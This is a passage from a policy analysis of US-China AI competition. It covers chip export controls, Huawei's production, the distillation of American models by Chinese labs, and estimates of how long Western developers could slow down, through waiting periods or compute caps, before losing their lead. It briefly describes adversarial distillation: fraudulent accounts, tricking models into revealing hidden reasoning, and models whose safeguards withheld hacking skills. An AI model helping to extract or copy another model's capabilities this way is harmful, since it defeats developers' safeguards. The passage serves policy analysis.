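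Huawei's chips have been especially hard to use for training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western chips.

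Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* forecasts that China will break free of foreign suppliers much sooner, in 2027 or 2028. It cites Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips, which rose nearly fourteenfold from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion in late 2025. But Huawei relied on a lot of Taiwanese silicon and Korean memory, so this growth is weak evidence of independence. In an optimistic case from Epoch AI, China expands its memory production enormously by 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents a year, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

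### Do the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Huang has argued for years that controls hurt American industry. He told an interviewer in April that conceding the Chinese market "is a disservice to our country". If Nvidia sells fewer chips in China, more customers and money go to Huawei, and China becomes independent sooner.

The Institute for Progress replies that supply, not demand, limits Huawei, which can't make enough chips for its existing customers, largely because of the controls on chipmaking machines. The institute also argues that Beijing would reserve some demand for Chinese chips even if American ones were freely available, as it did when it banned purchases of the H20. Anthropic adds that China's largest chip programmes began years before the controls, and quotes an executive at a big Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow those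 programmes.

These replies are convincing about how many chips Huawei can make over the next few years, but less convincing about how good those chips will be. Nvidia's software is good partly because the best AI developers push it to its limits and report what breaks. The controls now give Chinese developers a reason to do the same for Huawei, and Epoch AI thinks this feedback could improve Huawei's chips faster than their published specifications suggest. After the November rule, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance moved spending from Nvidia chips to domestic ones. They would have had much less reason to switch if they could have bought or rented any chips they wanted.

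Controls therefore probably reduce China's compute this decade but make its chip industry stronger in the next. Amodei accepts that China will probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but he considers this almost irrelevant because he expects the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest. Someone who thinks powerful AI will take until 2040, or who wants a pause long enough to reach the 2030s, has more reason to worry about that catch-up.

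### Signs that the shortage is real

Chinese companies have paid heavily to get around the controls. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and buyers get no support from Nvidia when something breaks. Companies would not pay this much, or go to the trouble of training models in Malaysia, if Huawei's chips worked as well for them.

The chip shortage also affects Chinese AI companies' customers. After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot nearly ran out of server capacity and had to pause new subscriptions while it added more, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still relies on Western hardware for most of the output its models produce for users.

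China's leaders have also admitted weaknesses. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that the country had to "face up to the gap" in basic theory and key technologies. According to Anthropic, executives at China's top AI companies have said they expect to fall further behind for lack of compute. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in highlighting such remarks. But the companies' behaviour also suggests that a lack of compute is holding them back.

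Beijing has caused some of the shortage itself by not letting in the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which would add about a fifth to ChinaTalk's estimate of the total compute China can use. If it considered chips the most urgent need of its AI companies, it would presumably have let them in. It seems to have decided that an independent chip industry is worth some delay now, which fits the view that it isn't racing to be first to superintelligence.

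### Why the gap is still only months

The strongest evidence against the controls is that Chinese models stayed only months behind American ones with a small fraction of the compute. Chinese engineers have learned to get more out of each chip, for example by processing many users' requests together. Chan, who testified to a House committee in April 2026, thinks limited compute is one reason why China concentrates on efficient models and practical uses. If the shortage made Chinese companies better at both, the controls may have partly backfired.

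But efficiency was improving everywhere. When DeepSeek startled investors with a cheap and capable model in January 2025, Amodei said the model was roughly in line with the industry's trend, with the cost of a given capability falling about fourfold a year. A company with more compute can also run more experiments, which helps it find efficient methods. Chinese companies have had other help too, including distillation from American models.

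The controls also started slowly. Chinese companies could legally buy chips almost as good as the best until October 2023 and the H20 until April 2025, and they used the chips they bought for years. The small gap in 2024 is therefore weak evidence of how well strict controls would work, because China had not yet faced any.

### What would have happened without them

Chhabra, who heads national security at Anthropic, told the senators that the important question about the controls was "where would we be in the AI competition with the CCP without them?" Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, so analysts have to estimate it from assumptions.

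One way to measure the effect of the controls is to estimate how many chips China would have bought without them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies account for about 15% of combined US and Chinese AI investment, and China has about 22% of the world's data-centre capacity. If Chinese companies bought a similar share of Nvidia's chips in 2026, they would get the equivalent of 3.4 to 5 million H100s. If smuggling continues at last year's rate, they will get perhaps 1.5 million. By this estimate, the controls and Beijing's own import limits have together cut the computing power China adds in a year to between a third and a half of what it would have been. Renting computing power overseas makes up for part of the loss.

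This estimate could be too low, because it assumes that Huawei would be no better off without the controls. Without them, TSMC could have made Huawei's chips, or SMIC could have bought EUV machines. The estimate also assumes that Nvidia's output is fixed. If so, every chip sold to China would be one that an American company could not buy, and the controls may have helped American developers as much as they hindered Chinese ones.

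It is harder to convert lost compute into months of lost progress. The world's stock of AI compute will roughly double in 2026. At that rate, a country with half the compute it would otherwise have reaches each level of compute about a year later. But in the middle of 2026, Chinese models were only about five months behind the leading models. Unless China would have been ahead without the controls, they cannot have delayed it by more than five months so far. Chinese companies must have made up much of the difference through efficiency, copying and rented chips.

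Rule changes also provide evidence of how well the controls work. Smuggling surged after the United States stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, which suggests that the ban hurt Chinese companies but that they could replace some of the chips they lost. Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's warning after the November 2026 rule are some of the best evidence so far that a strict control can slow Chinese development, although the effect may fade if companies find new ways to get chips.

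Anthropic goes further and says that closing the remaining loopholes and stopping distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. That is possible, since the American advantage in compute is growing and AI increasingly does the research. However, no one has shown in detail how a given chip shortage would cause a delay that long. The estimate also depends on the American government enforcing the rules much better than it has so far.

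### Do the controls make restraint easier?

In early 2025, Amodei argued for export controls on the grounds that a country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, and speeding up leaves less time to be careful. If controls put the United States two years ahead, it might spend six months of that on safety and still lead. Slowing model development also need not slow chip production. American companies could keep adding compute much faster than Chinese ones during a slowdown, and would resume development with a larger advantage than before.

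Tighter controls would take time to help, because they don't affect the chips China already has, which Chinese companies will go on using for years. A government that wants to slow down next spring can count on the lead it has now, plus whatever the November rule adds by then.

The controls also make diplomacy with China harder. China answered an earlier round of restrictions by cutting off exports of rare earth minerals and magnets, and Lutnick said that the United States had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restore those exports, according to SemiAnalysis. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts see the latest curbs as a test of the fragile détente between Trump and Xi. Chinese reactions to Amodei's first essay suggest that new restrictions also make it harder for Beijing to believe an American offer of mutual restraint.

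Anthropic thinks talks on safety have the best chance when the United States has a large lead. A weaker China might have more to gain from a deal, but it might also refuse one that would keep it far behind. There is little evidence so far for either view.

Washington could offer to relax some controls in exchange for Chinese restraint. More H200s would probably win few concessions, since Beijing is already turning them away. Beijing would value chip-making machines more, but China could keep using them even if the deal collapsed. Rented compute is easier to take back. As Amodei pointed out, a supplier can cut off access to a data centre immediately, although the customer keeps any model it has already trained. American officials could therefore let Chinese companies rent chips abroad for as long as China kept its side of the bargain. The November rule now restricts this kind of access.

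## Would Chinese progress slow if the Western frontier slowed?

Opponents of a Western slowdown often warn that China would overtake the United States, and some also say that Chinese companies got this far by copying American models. *America First* points out that these claims are in tension. If Chinese progress mostly follows American progress, slowing the American frontier would slow both countries, and much of the lead would survive. If it doesn't, each month of American delay takes about a month off the lead. How much of the lead would survive depends on the size of the follower effect, the part of a trailing country's progress that comes from copying or learning from the leader.

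Even a large follower effect would take time to show. Chinese models were about five months behind in July, so Chinese developers would run short of things to copy only once they had matched the American models already on sale.

### Ideas, people and secrets

Published research is the oldest channel. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind almost every language model, in a 2017 paper that anyone could build on. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) credits OpenAI and Google with most of the big ideas since then, including models that reason in writing before they answer. Leading companies now reveal much less about their methods. Pacing would give them fewer new ideas to publish, but old papers would stay available and university researchers would keep publishing new ones.

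A rival can also learn a lot just from knowing that something works. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that others soon beat once Roger Bannister had shown it was possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing the first one, o1, in 2024. One of these, DeepSeek's R1, may have needed only a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess. This kind of learning is hard to prevent, because a company that announces a powerful model without selling it still shows its rivals what to attempt.

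People carry know-how between companies, and pacing would not stop them from changing jobs. Helen Toner, who heads the research centre CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told senators in April that a valuable training secret may be a single sentence, and that researchers often take such secrets to their next employer in their heads (Toner, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). Moonshot's founder earned his doctorate in Pittsburgh, according to Fortune (2026). But hiring probably helps the United States more than China. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute* notes that DeepSeek's founder reportedly made a point of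 hiring homegrown talent.

Theft could matter far more than hiring, but its scale is unknown, and the most successful thefts may never come to light. Toner describes three cases and links only one to a Chinese national. In 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how it develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, of taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American AI companies.

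The worst case would be the theft of a frontier model's weights, a file of perhaps several terabytes that contains everything the model has learned. The thief would immediately have the model's abilities without doing the research. Delaying a model's release does nothing to prevent this, and it keeps a valuable secret on the company's servers for longer. Any plan to hold models back therefore needs much better security.

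Open-weight Western models are a smaller channel. US agencies say Moonshot used models including gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for training. Nobody can cut off a rival's access to a model it has already downloaded. But the best open-weight models are now Chinese, so Chinese companies have little to gain from Western ones unless an American company publishes something much stronger. A pacing agreement that did not cover open releases would still allow this.

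### How much can distillation transfer?

Training on a stronger model's answers is the simplest form of distillation. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from an American think tank, describes others. Developers can trick the stronger model into revealing its hidden reasoning, or use it to remove errors from their training data or grade their own model's output. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. The project appears in a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

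Distillation also lets a Chinese company use American chips without importing any, because the American company's data centre produces the answers that the Chinese model trains on. This is especially valuable for companies that can't buy enough chips.

DeepSeek's experiments give some idea of how much ability distillation can transfer. A 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model, much smaller than R1, was trained on R1's outputs and scored 94% on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97%. On a set of difficult science questions, it scored 62% and R1 scored 72%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored only 34% on the science questions. From this and other evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can bring a company close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less compute. American companies had about ten times as much compute as their poorer rivals, so distillation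 would close part of the gap but probably not all of it.

Copying answers has also become less useful as reinforcement learning has become more important. A model trained this way has to make its own attempts at many problems, and it learns from the ones that succeed. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that copied answers mostly help a model get started, and that even this help is optional. DeepSeek trained an experimental version of R1 without any worked examples, and it still learned to reason, though less efficiently. Beren works at Zyphra, a company that also distils, and so has some interest in playing down the benefits.

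The argument is strongest for mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is weaker for tasks such as rewriting a large program, where checking whether an attempt succeeded requires a very capable model. An American model can do that checking, and Anthropic says it caught DeepSeek using Claude that way.

Chinese companies also use American models as ordinary tools. According to US agencies, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, to write and review its internal software. This could speed up research even if none of the output became training data, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. The benefit should shrink as Chinese models get better at coding.

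Slower releases would limit both distillation and the use of American models as tools, but they would not take away the models that Chinese companies can already use.

### The accusations and the replies

Around the release of R1 in early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models' hidden reasoning. The most detailed accusation came a year later, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek.

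Anthropic identified the companies through internet addresses and other data about the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot verify much of this, but Google and OpenAI reported similar activity. Lawfare notes that Google described one campaign of 100,000 queries.

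Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that MiniMax and Moonshot could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is enough to make a real difference, since his institute used about 20 billion to fine-tune a model at one stage of its training. Lambert thought DeepSeek's share was negligible, but by his method it would be 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. Though much smaller than the other companies' share, this is significant compared with the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used in the corresponding stage of R1.

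The US government took up the issue in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kratsios conceded that the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original". In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) replied that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. In July, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026).

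On 8 September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI went further. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It says that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

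The advisory gives little evidence for the word "core", and some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The claim about Kimi K3 could be true, but Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, so the copying could hardly have affected more than the last stages of training.

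China's commerce ministry rejected the charge in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said that the accusations lacked evidence, that Chinese models appeared too soon after American ones for copying to explain them, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

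Chinese officials were more flexible in private. According to AsiaOne, they told American officials at talks in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no firm commitments.

Large-scale distillation almost certainly took place. Several American companies detected it, and Chinese researchers describe using American models in published papers. Sources disagree about how much it helped. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner, who has less reason than either side to exaggerate, also thinks it is unlikely to be the main factor.

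### What Chinese companies have invented

Chinese developers have also produced methods of their own. DeepSeek designed a method that greatly reduces the memory needed for attention, the part of a model that relates each word to the others. It also devised a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question and needs less computing power. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, for an improvement to attention.

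Moonshot built Kimi K3 on two new designs for moving information through a model. According to Mowshowitz, Moonshot says that these designs and better training methods let Kimi K3 get about 2.5 times as much out of the same compute as Kimi K2. He thinks distillation clearly contributed to Kimi K3 but is "nothing close to the whole story". The model is also nearly twice as large as any earlier open-weight model, which explains many of its gains. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, another think tank, likewise gave most of the credit to talent, infrastructure and resources.

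American companies also borrow from Chinese ones. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. *America First* credits Chinese companies with several techniques that are now central to American models. If Western restraint let Chinese companies move ahead, American companies could learn from them, at least while those companies kept publishing their papers and weights.

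### Could China carry on alone?

A company that catches up by copying the leader can go on to overtake it. Lambert points out that a student can pass its teacher, as happened inside Anthropic when the medium-sized Claude Sonnet for a time outperformed the larger Claude Opus. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, published in the newsletter Interconnected after its author visited most of China's leading AI companies, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that the companies distil mainly because they lack good training data. American developers can buy such data from companies that pay doctors, programmers and other experts to write out solutions. China has no comparable industry, and one team that tried Chinese suppliers found the quality poor.

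This shortage affects independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax more than Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi, which can draw on data from their other businesses. Interconnected therefore expects a loss of access to be a temporary setback, mostly for the independents. Paying experts is expensive and slow, but China has plenty of them, and creating a data industry is much easier than building the most advanced chip-making machines.

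Chinese companies' limited compute is a better reason to expect a slowdown. Finding new methods takes many experiments, and Epoch AI says that AI companies spend most of their compute on these rather than on the final training of a model. When an American company publishes a result or sells a better model, it saves its rivals some failed experiments. Without that help, a Chinese company would have to run more of those experiments itself, with far fewer chips than its American rivals have. Even Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap between Chinese and American AI "may" be widening.

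There is only one rough historical test. Chinese companies took 14 months to pass GPT-4 and did not take the lead, even though the frontier was moving slowly. But they were much less experienced then, and many had only just begun to build large language models.

Kimi K3 gives a very rough idea of the present effect. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought its pre-training, the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, was about eight months behind the frontier. Mowshowitz put the whole model about six months behind and thought distillation was one reason the later stages were closer. If it were the only reason, distillation would have saved about two months. That may be too high, because good engineering must explain some of the difference, or too low, because distillation may also have helped with pre-training. The estimate also leaves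 out every other channel.

In a long American slowdown, Chinese companies would therefore most plausibly match the last American models on sale and then progress more slowly than they do today, though they would be unlikely to stop. Progress would probably slow most at the independent companies and in skills that need a lot of experimentation.

### Slower release or slower research?

A company can delay selling a new model without slowing its research. *America First* suggests that American companies could coordinate such delays to slow the spread of new capabilities while keeping their lead. During a delay, Chinese companies would have no new model to distil or use as a coding assistant, but American research would continue.

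The United States tried something close to this in June 2026, when it used export controls to block foreign access to Anthropic's best models. The block lasted a few weeks, too short for anyone to learn much about the effect on Chinese developers. A longer delay would be expensive because AI companies need revenue from their best models to pay for the next ones. Lambert doubts that any leading developer would give up selling direct access to its models, which other companies build into their own products. Restricting access also affects allies. In September, Chen and Li cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, which worried British officials.

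Slower release would reduce some dangers, because fewer criminals could use the newest models and defenders would have more time to prepare. It would not reduce the danger that worries Amodei most, AI that rapidly improves itself inside a company. It could make that danger worse, since the public would know less about the strongest systems. Governments would need another source of information. Toner recommends that companies disclose their test results, the goals they train models to pursue and how much of their research AI now does. She argues that this information overlaps very little with the trade secrets that foreign rivals want, though rivals could still learn what is possible from published test results.

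Slowing research itself would address the internal danger but would protect the lead less well. Chinese companies would keep catching up with models already on sale, while American companies would no longer be pulling ahead.

The two kinds of delay can also work against each other. If a company sold a new model during Amodei's proposed waiting period, a Chinese rival could get access through a reseller and use it for research before the company itself was allowed to. A waiting period would protect the lead better if it also delayed sales, or at least limited them to customers whose identity the company had checked.

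Delaying releases would also make China look closer than it was, because most comparisons use only public models. scaling01 suspects this explains much of the excitement over Kimi K3, which appeared while American companies were holding back their most capable models. A government that wanted to keep public support for slower releases would have to explain that the real gap was larger than the one between public models.

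### What would settle it?

The most direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, once with data distilled from American models and once without. According to CNAS, nobody outside the Chinese companies can do this, because it would require the original model, its private training data and the distilled data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller experiments are affordable, but their results might not apply to the largest models. Even the full experiment would measure only the effect of distillation, leaving out hiring, theft and the benefit of knowing what works.

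Spending records could capture more of these channels. A company that learns from the leader should need fewer experiments, leaving more of its research compute for final training runs. When Epoch AI checked two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending, MiniMax fitted this pattern and Z.ai did not. With so few companies, the result was inconclusive.

Chinese models' weaknesses may also indicate how much they learned from American models. Kimi K3 was among the best models at ordinary coding but well behind at hacking, and Anthropic's safeguards stop Fable from helping with many hacking tasks. Mowshowitz found it an interesting possibility that Moonshot couldn't copy skills that Fable wouldn't demonstrate. Another explanation is that Kimi K3 is worse at complex reasoning. Testing many Chinese models both on skills that American models refuse to demonstrate and on skills that they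 don't would help to distinguish between these explanations.

A long gap between American releases would provide the best evidence. If the follower effect is large, Chinese models should improve more slowly as they approach the latest American model on sale, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax should slow more than ByteDance and Tencent. If the effect is small, Chinese models should pass the American one at close to their usual pace. Analysts would have to allow for the chip restrictions of November 2026, which could slow the same companies for a different reason.

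## How long could Western developers slow down before losing the lead?

How long Western developers could slow down before losing their lead depends on the size of the lead, how much they slow down and how fast Chinese developers keep moving. A formula can combine these factors into an estimate in months. It is too simple to serve as a forecast, but it shows which factor matters most.

### The arithmetic

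Suppose the United States leads by L months, American companies slow to a fraction s of their normal speed, and Chinese companies move at speed r, where 1 is the normal American speed. The gap then shrinks by r − s each month, so China catches up after L/(r − s) months. By then, American companies are L(1 − s)/(r − s) months behind where they would normally have been, which is the delay gained by slowing down.

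Epoch AI found that the American lead averaged seven months up to the end of 2025. With a lead of that size, if American companies worked at half speed and Chinese companies did not slow down, China would catch up after 14 months. American companies would have made seven months' progress in that time, so the delay would be seven months.

When r is 1, the delay equals the lead however much the Americans slow down. A complete halt would use up the seven-month lead in seven months, and working at 90% of normal speed would use it up in almost six years. The delay would be seven months either way, because Chinese companies would still reach each capability seven months after the Americans had originally been due to reach it.

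The result changes quickly if Chinese companies slow down too. The table assumes that American companies work at half speed. It includes a lead of five months, roughly what the tests of Kimi K3 suggested in July.

| Chinese speed (r) | 7-month lead: months until parity | Delay gained | 5-month lead: months until parity | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 23 | 12 | 17 | 8 |
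| 0.7 | 35 | 17.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 0.6 | 70 | 35 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.5 | never | no limit | never | no limit |

The follower effect therefore matters more than a month or two of lead. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that China was four to eight months behind, but would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. In the formula, Chinese companies would then average between a third and two-thirds of the normal American speed. The group concluded that the United States could gain at most a year or so by slowing down alone.

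A cautious government would end a slowdown well before China caught up. To keep a two-month margin, it could give up only three months of a five-month lead. It would also have to allow for error in the estimate of that lead, since Epoch AI's results for Kimi K3 are consistent with a lag of under three months to about seven.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every month of progress as equal, but recursive self-improvement would make later months worth much more. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's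 human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed down.

If AI progress kept accelerating, a five-month lead could be the difference between a very good research assistant and a system that outperforms every human expert. Western developers could still slow down by the same number of months before losing the lead, but misjudging China's position by a few weeks would do far more damage.

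The AI Futures Project argues that time is most valuable late in an intelligence explosion, when the danger is greater and researchers have more capable AI to study and to help them. That is a reason to save the lead for later. But a government that plans to slow down later might change its mind, or argue about whether the moment had come until it had passed. The group's members disagree about whether an aggressive slowdown would already be worthwhile, but they all favour trying a moderate one now, for practice.

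The formula also leaves out the possibility of rebuilding a lead after parity. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a lead in models can be rebuilt because the main American advantage is in compute, about nine to one. A leading American company has around 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, but Parrack thinks the extra compute might make research 1.9 times as fast when the two companies' models are equally good. At that rate, an American company that had let China draw level could be five months ahead again in less than six months.

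Parrack's argument seems too optimistic. If American companies were advancing at nearly twice China's speed, the gap would have grown by many months since early 2025, and it has not. Chinese companies have presumably kept up through copying and efficient engineering, and they would start copying again as soon as the Americans moved ahead. The argument is stronger for a future in which AI does most of the research, because chips would then run the researchers as well as the experiments.

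Slowing down may also lose less time than expected, because developers already face delays at normal speed. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A company that worked more carefully might avoid some of these delays and lose little time overall. It might also use the time to protect its models from theft, which could let a rival erase the lead overnight. But a company can slow down and still have accidents or leave its servers badly protected.

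### What ordinary safety rules cost

The safety laws that American states have debated most ask large companies to publish a safety policy, test models for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and not punish whistleblowers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the cost of such rules. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models, had annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work itself, which is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion cost of training a model such as GPT-6.

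People at AI companies told Alexander that most of the burden would come from complexity, staffing and delay, and suggested 1% of training costs as a fairer figure. He added another 1% for later requirements such as outside audits and chips that reveal their location. With the total at 2%, an American company that could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as large.

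Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. On that scale, a 2% loss of compute would shorten the lead by three to six days. If he were badly wrong and the rules caused a 10% loss, the lead would shrink by about two and a half to five weeks. Speaker Johnson's warning that an emergency AI law would lose the race is hard to reconcile with either figure, unless the law did much more than require tests and reports.

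A law that makes companies wait for permission would slow them more than the 2025 bills Alexander was writing about, and a percentage of training costs is a poor measure of that delay. If an agency takes a month to approve each model, customers get it a month late, however little the tests cost. Alexander worries more about rules for the businesses that use AI. A Colorado law, for instance, required yearly assessments of whether AI discriminated against people, which could discourage schools and small companies from using it. He expects China to compete hardest in putting AI to use, so he thinks regulation could do the most damage there.

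### Waiting periods

During Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days, researchers would keep using the previous model, so their work would slow but not stop. The rule needs a precise starting date and a definition of use. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a more detailed version, in which the company would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. The company could then use that version only for testing until the wait ended. The wait would be ten days at first and might rise to 90, since problems that emerge over long tasks or among many cooperating agents take longer to find. The company could keep training the model during the wait, because a ban on training would give it a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

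Lifland estimated the effect with the AI Futures Project's mathematical model, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. He assumed the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. In the median result, a 60-to-90-day wait delays full automation of AI research by about two months. It delays AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, because the wait holds back each generation of models in turn.

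The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the short length of Anthropic's own trial, 14 days, to the pressure on AI companies to keep releasing models. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept the rule throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the same two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks. The estimated median effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay is only two or three days, because research continued during those weeks and training is only one part of the process. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

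*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The agreement with Lifland shows that others can repeat the calculation, but it does not test the model's assumptions, which matter a great deal. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changes one of them, making AI much slower to learn which experiments will prove useful outside the laboratory. This moves the arrival of AI that beats top experts at nearly everything from June 2027 to February 2029.

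### Limits on research compute

A company can also slow down by moving chips from research to other work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company log every job on its chips, identify those that help make models more capable, and publish the totals. An independent auditor would check them. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. A cap on capabilities research would shift most of that 64% to serving customers, safety research and misuse monitoring.

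They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. If 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast, as Parrack's conversion assumes, then cutting research compute from 64% to 15% would reduce the speed of research by about half, the same slowdown as in the table above.

Auditors would have trouble telling safety research from capabilities research, because many experiments serve both. The AI Futures Project's August proposal partly avoids this by requiring companies to use a quarter of their compute for research that they publish. A company could still use that share to make its models more capable, but its competitors would get the results without using their own compute. Those competitors would include Chinese companies, so the rule could shrink the lead it was meant to conserve.

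Slower growth in the total supply of compute would have a similar effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) predicts that if compute grew half as fast, the length of the tasks AI can complete would also grow half as fast. It reports some support for this from two families of open-weight models. A limit on new data centres might therefore slow frontier AI development without anyone having to classify experiments, but it would also reduce the American compute advantage.

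The estimates for all these measures, from smallest to largest, are:

| Measure | Estimated delay | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days | Other research continues |
| Safety rules costing 2% of training | 3–6 days | Tenfold compute is worth one to two years |
| 14-day waiting period | 2–5 weeks | The company keeps the rule throughout rapid self-improvement |
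| 60–90-day waiting period | 2–5 months | The rule covers every improvement from January 2027 |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | about a year | The cap starts in January 2027 |

All of these figures are calculated, not observed, and the waiting-period and compute-cap estimates depend on AI soon taking over most AI research. They also measure delays to somewhat different milestones. But they differ so much in size that the ranking is probably right, at least between the top and bottom of the table.

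Safety rules and the 14-day wait use up little of a five-month lead. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that this is too small a slowdown. He compares the 14 days to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If he is right about a measure, that measure can't also hand China the lead, because a rule that barely slows American companies gives China very little time.

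The full 60 to 90 days would use up much more of the lead. If Chinese companies did not slow down, a delay of 3.5 to five months would use up most or all of it by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. Amodei's claim that the United States has enough of an advantage for reasonable precautions therefore depends on the follower effect, chip controls, or both. Keeping the lead through a year-long delay from a compute cap would certainly depend on at least one of them.

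### The restraint that exists so far

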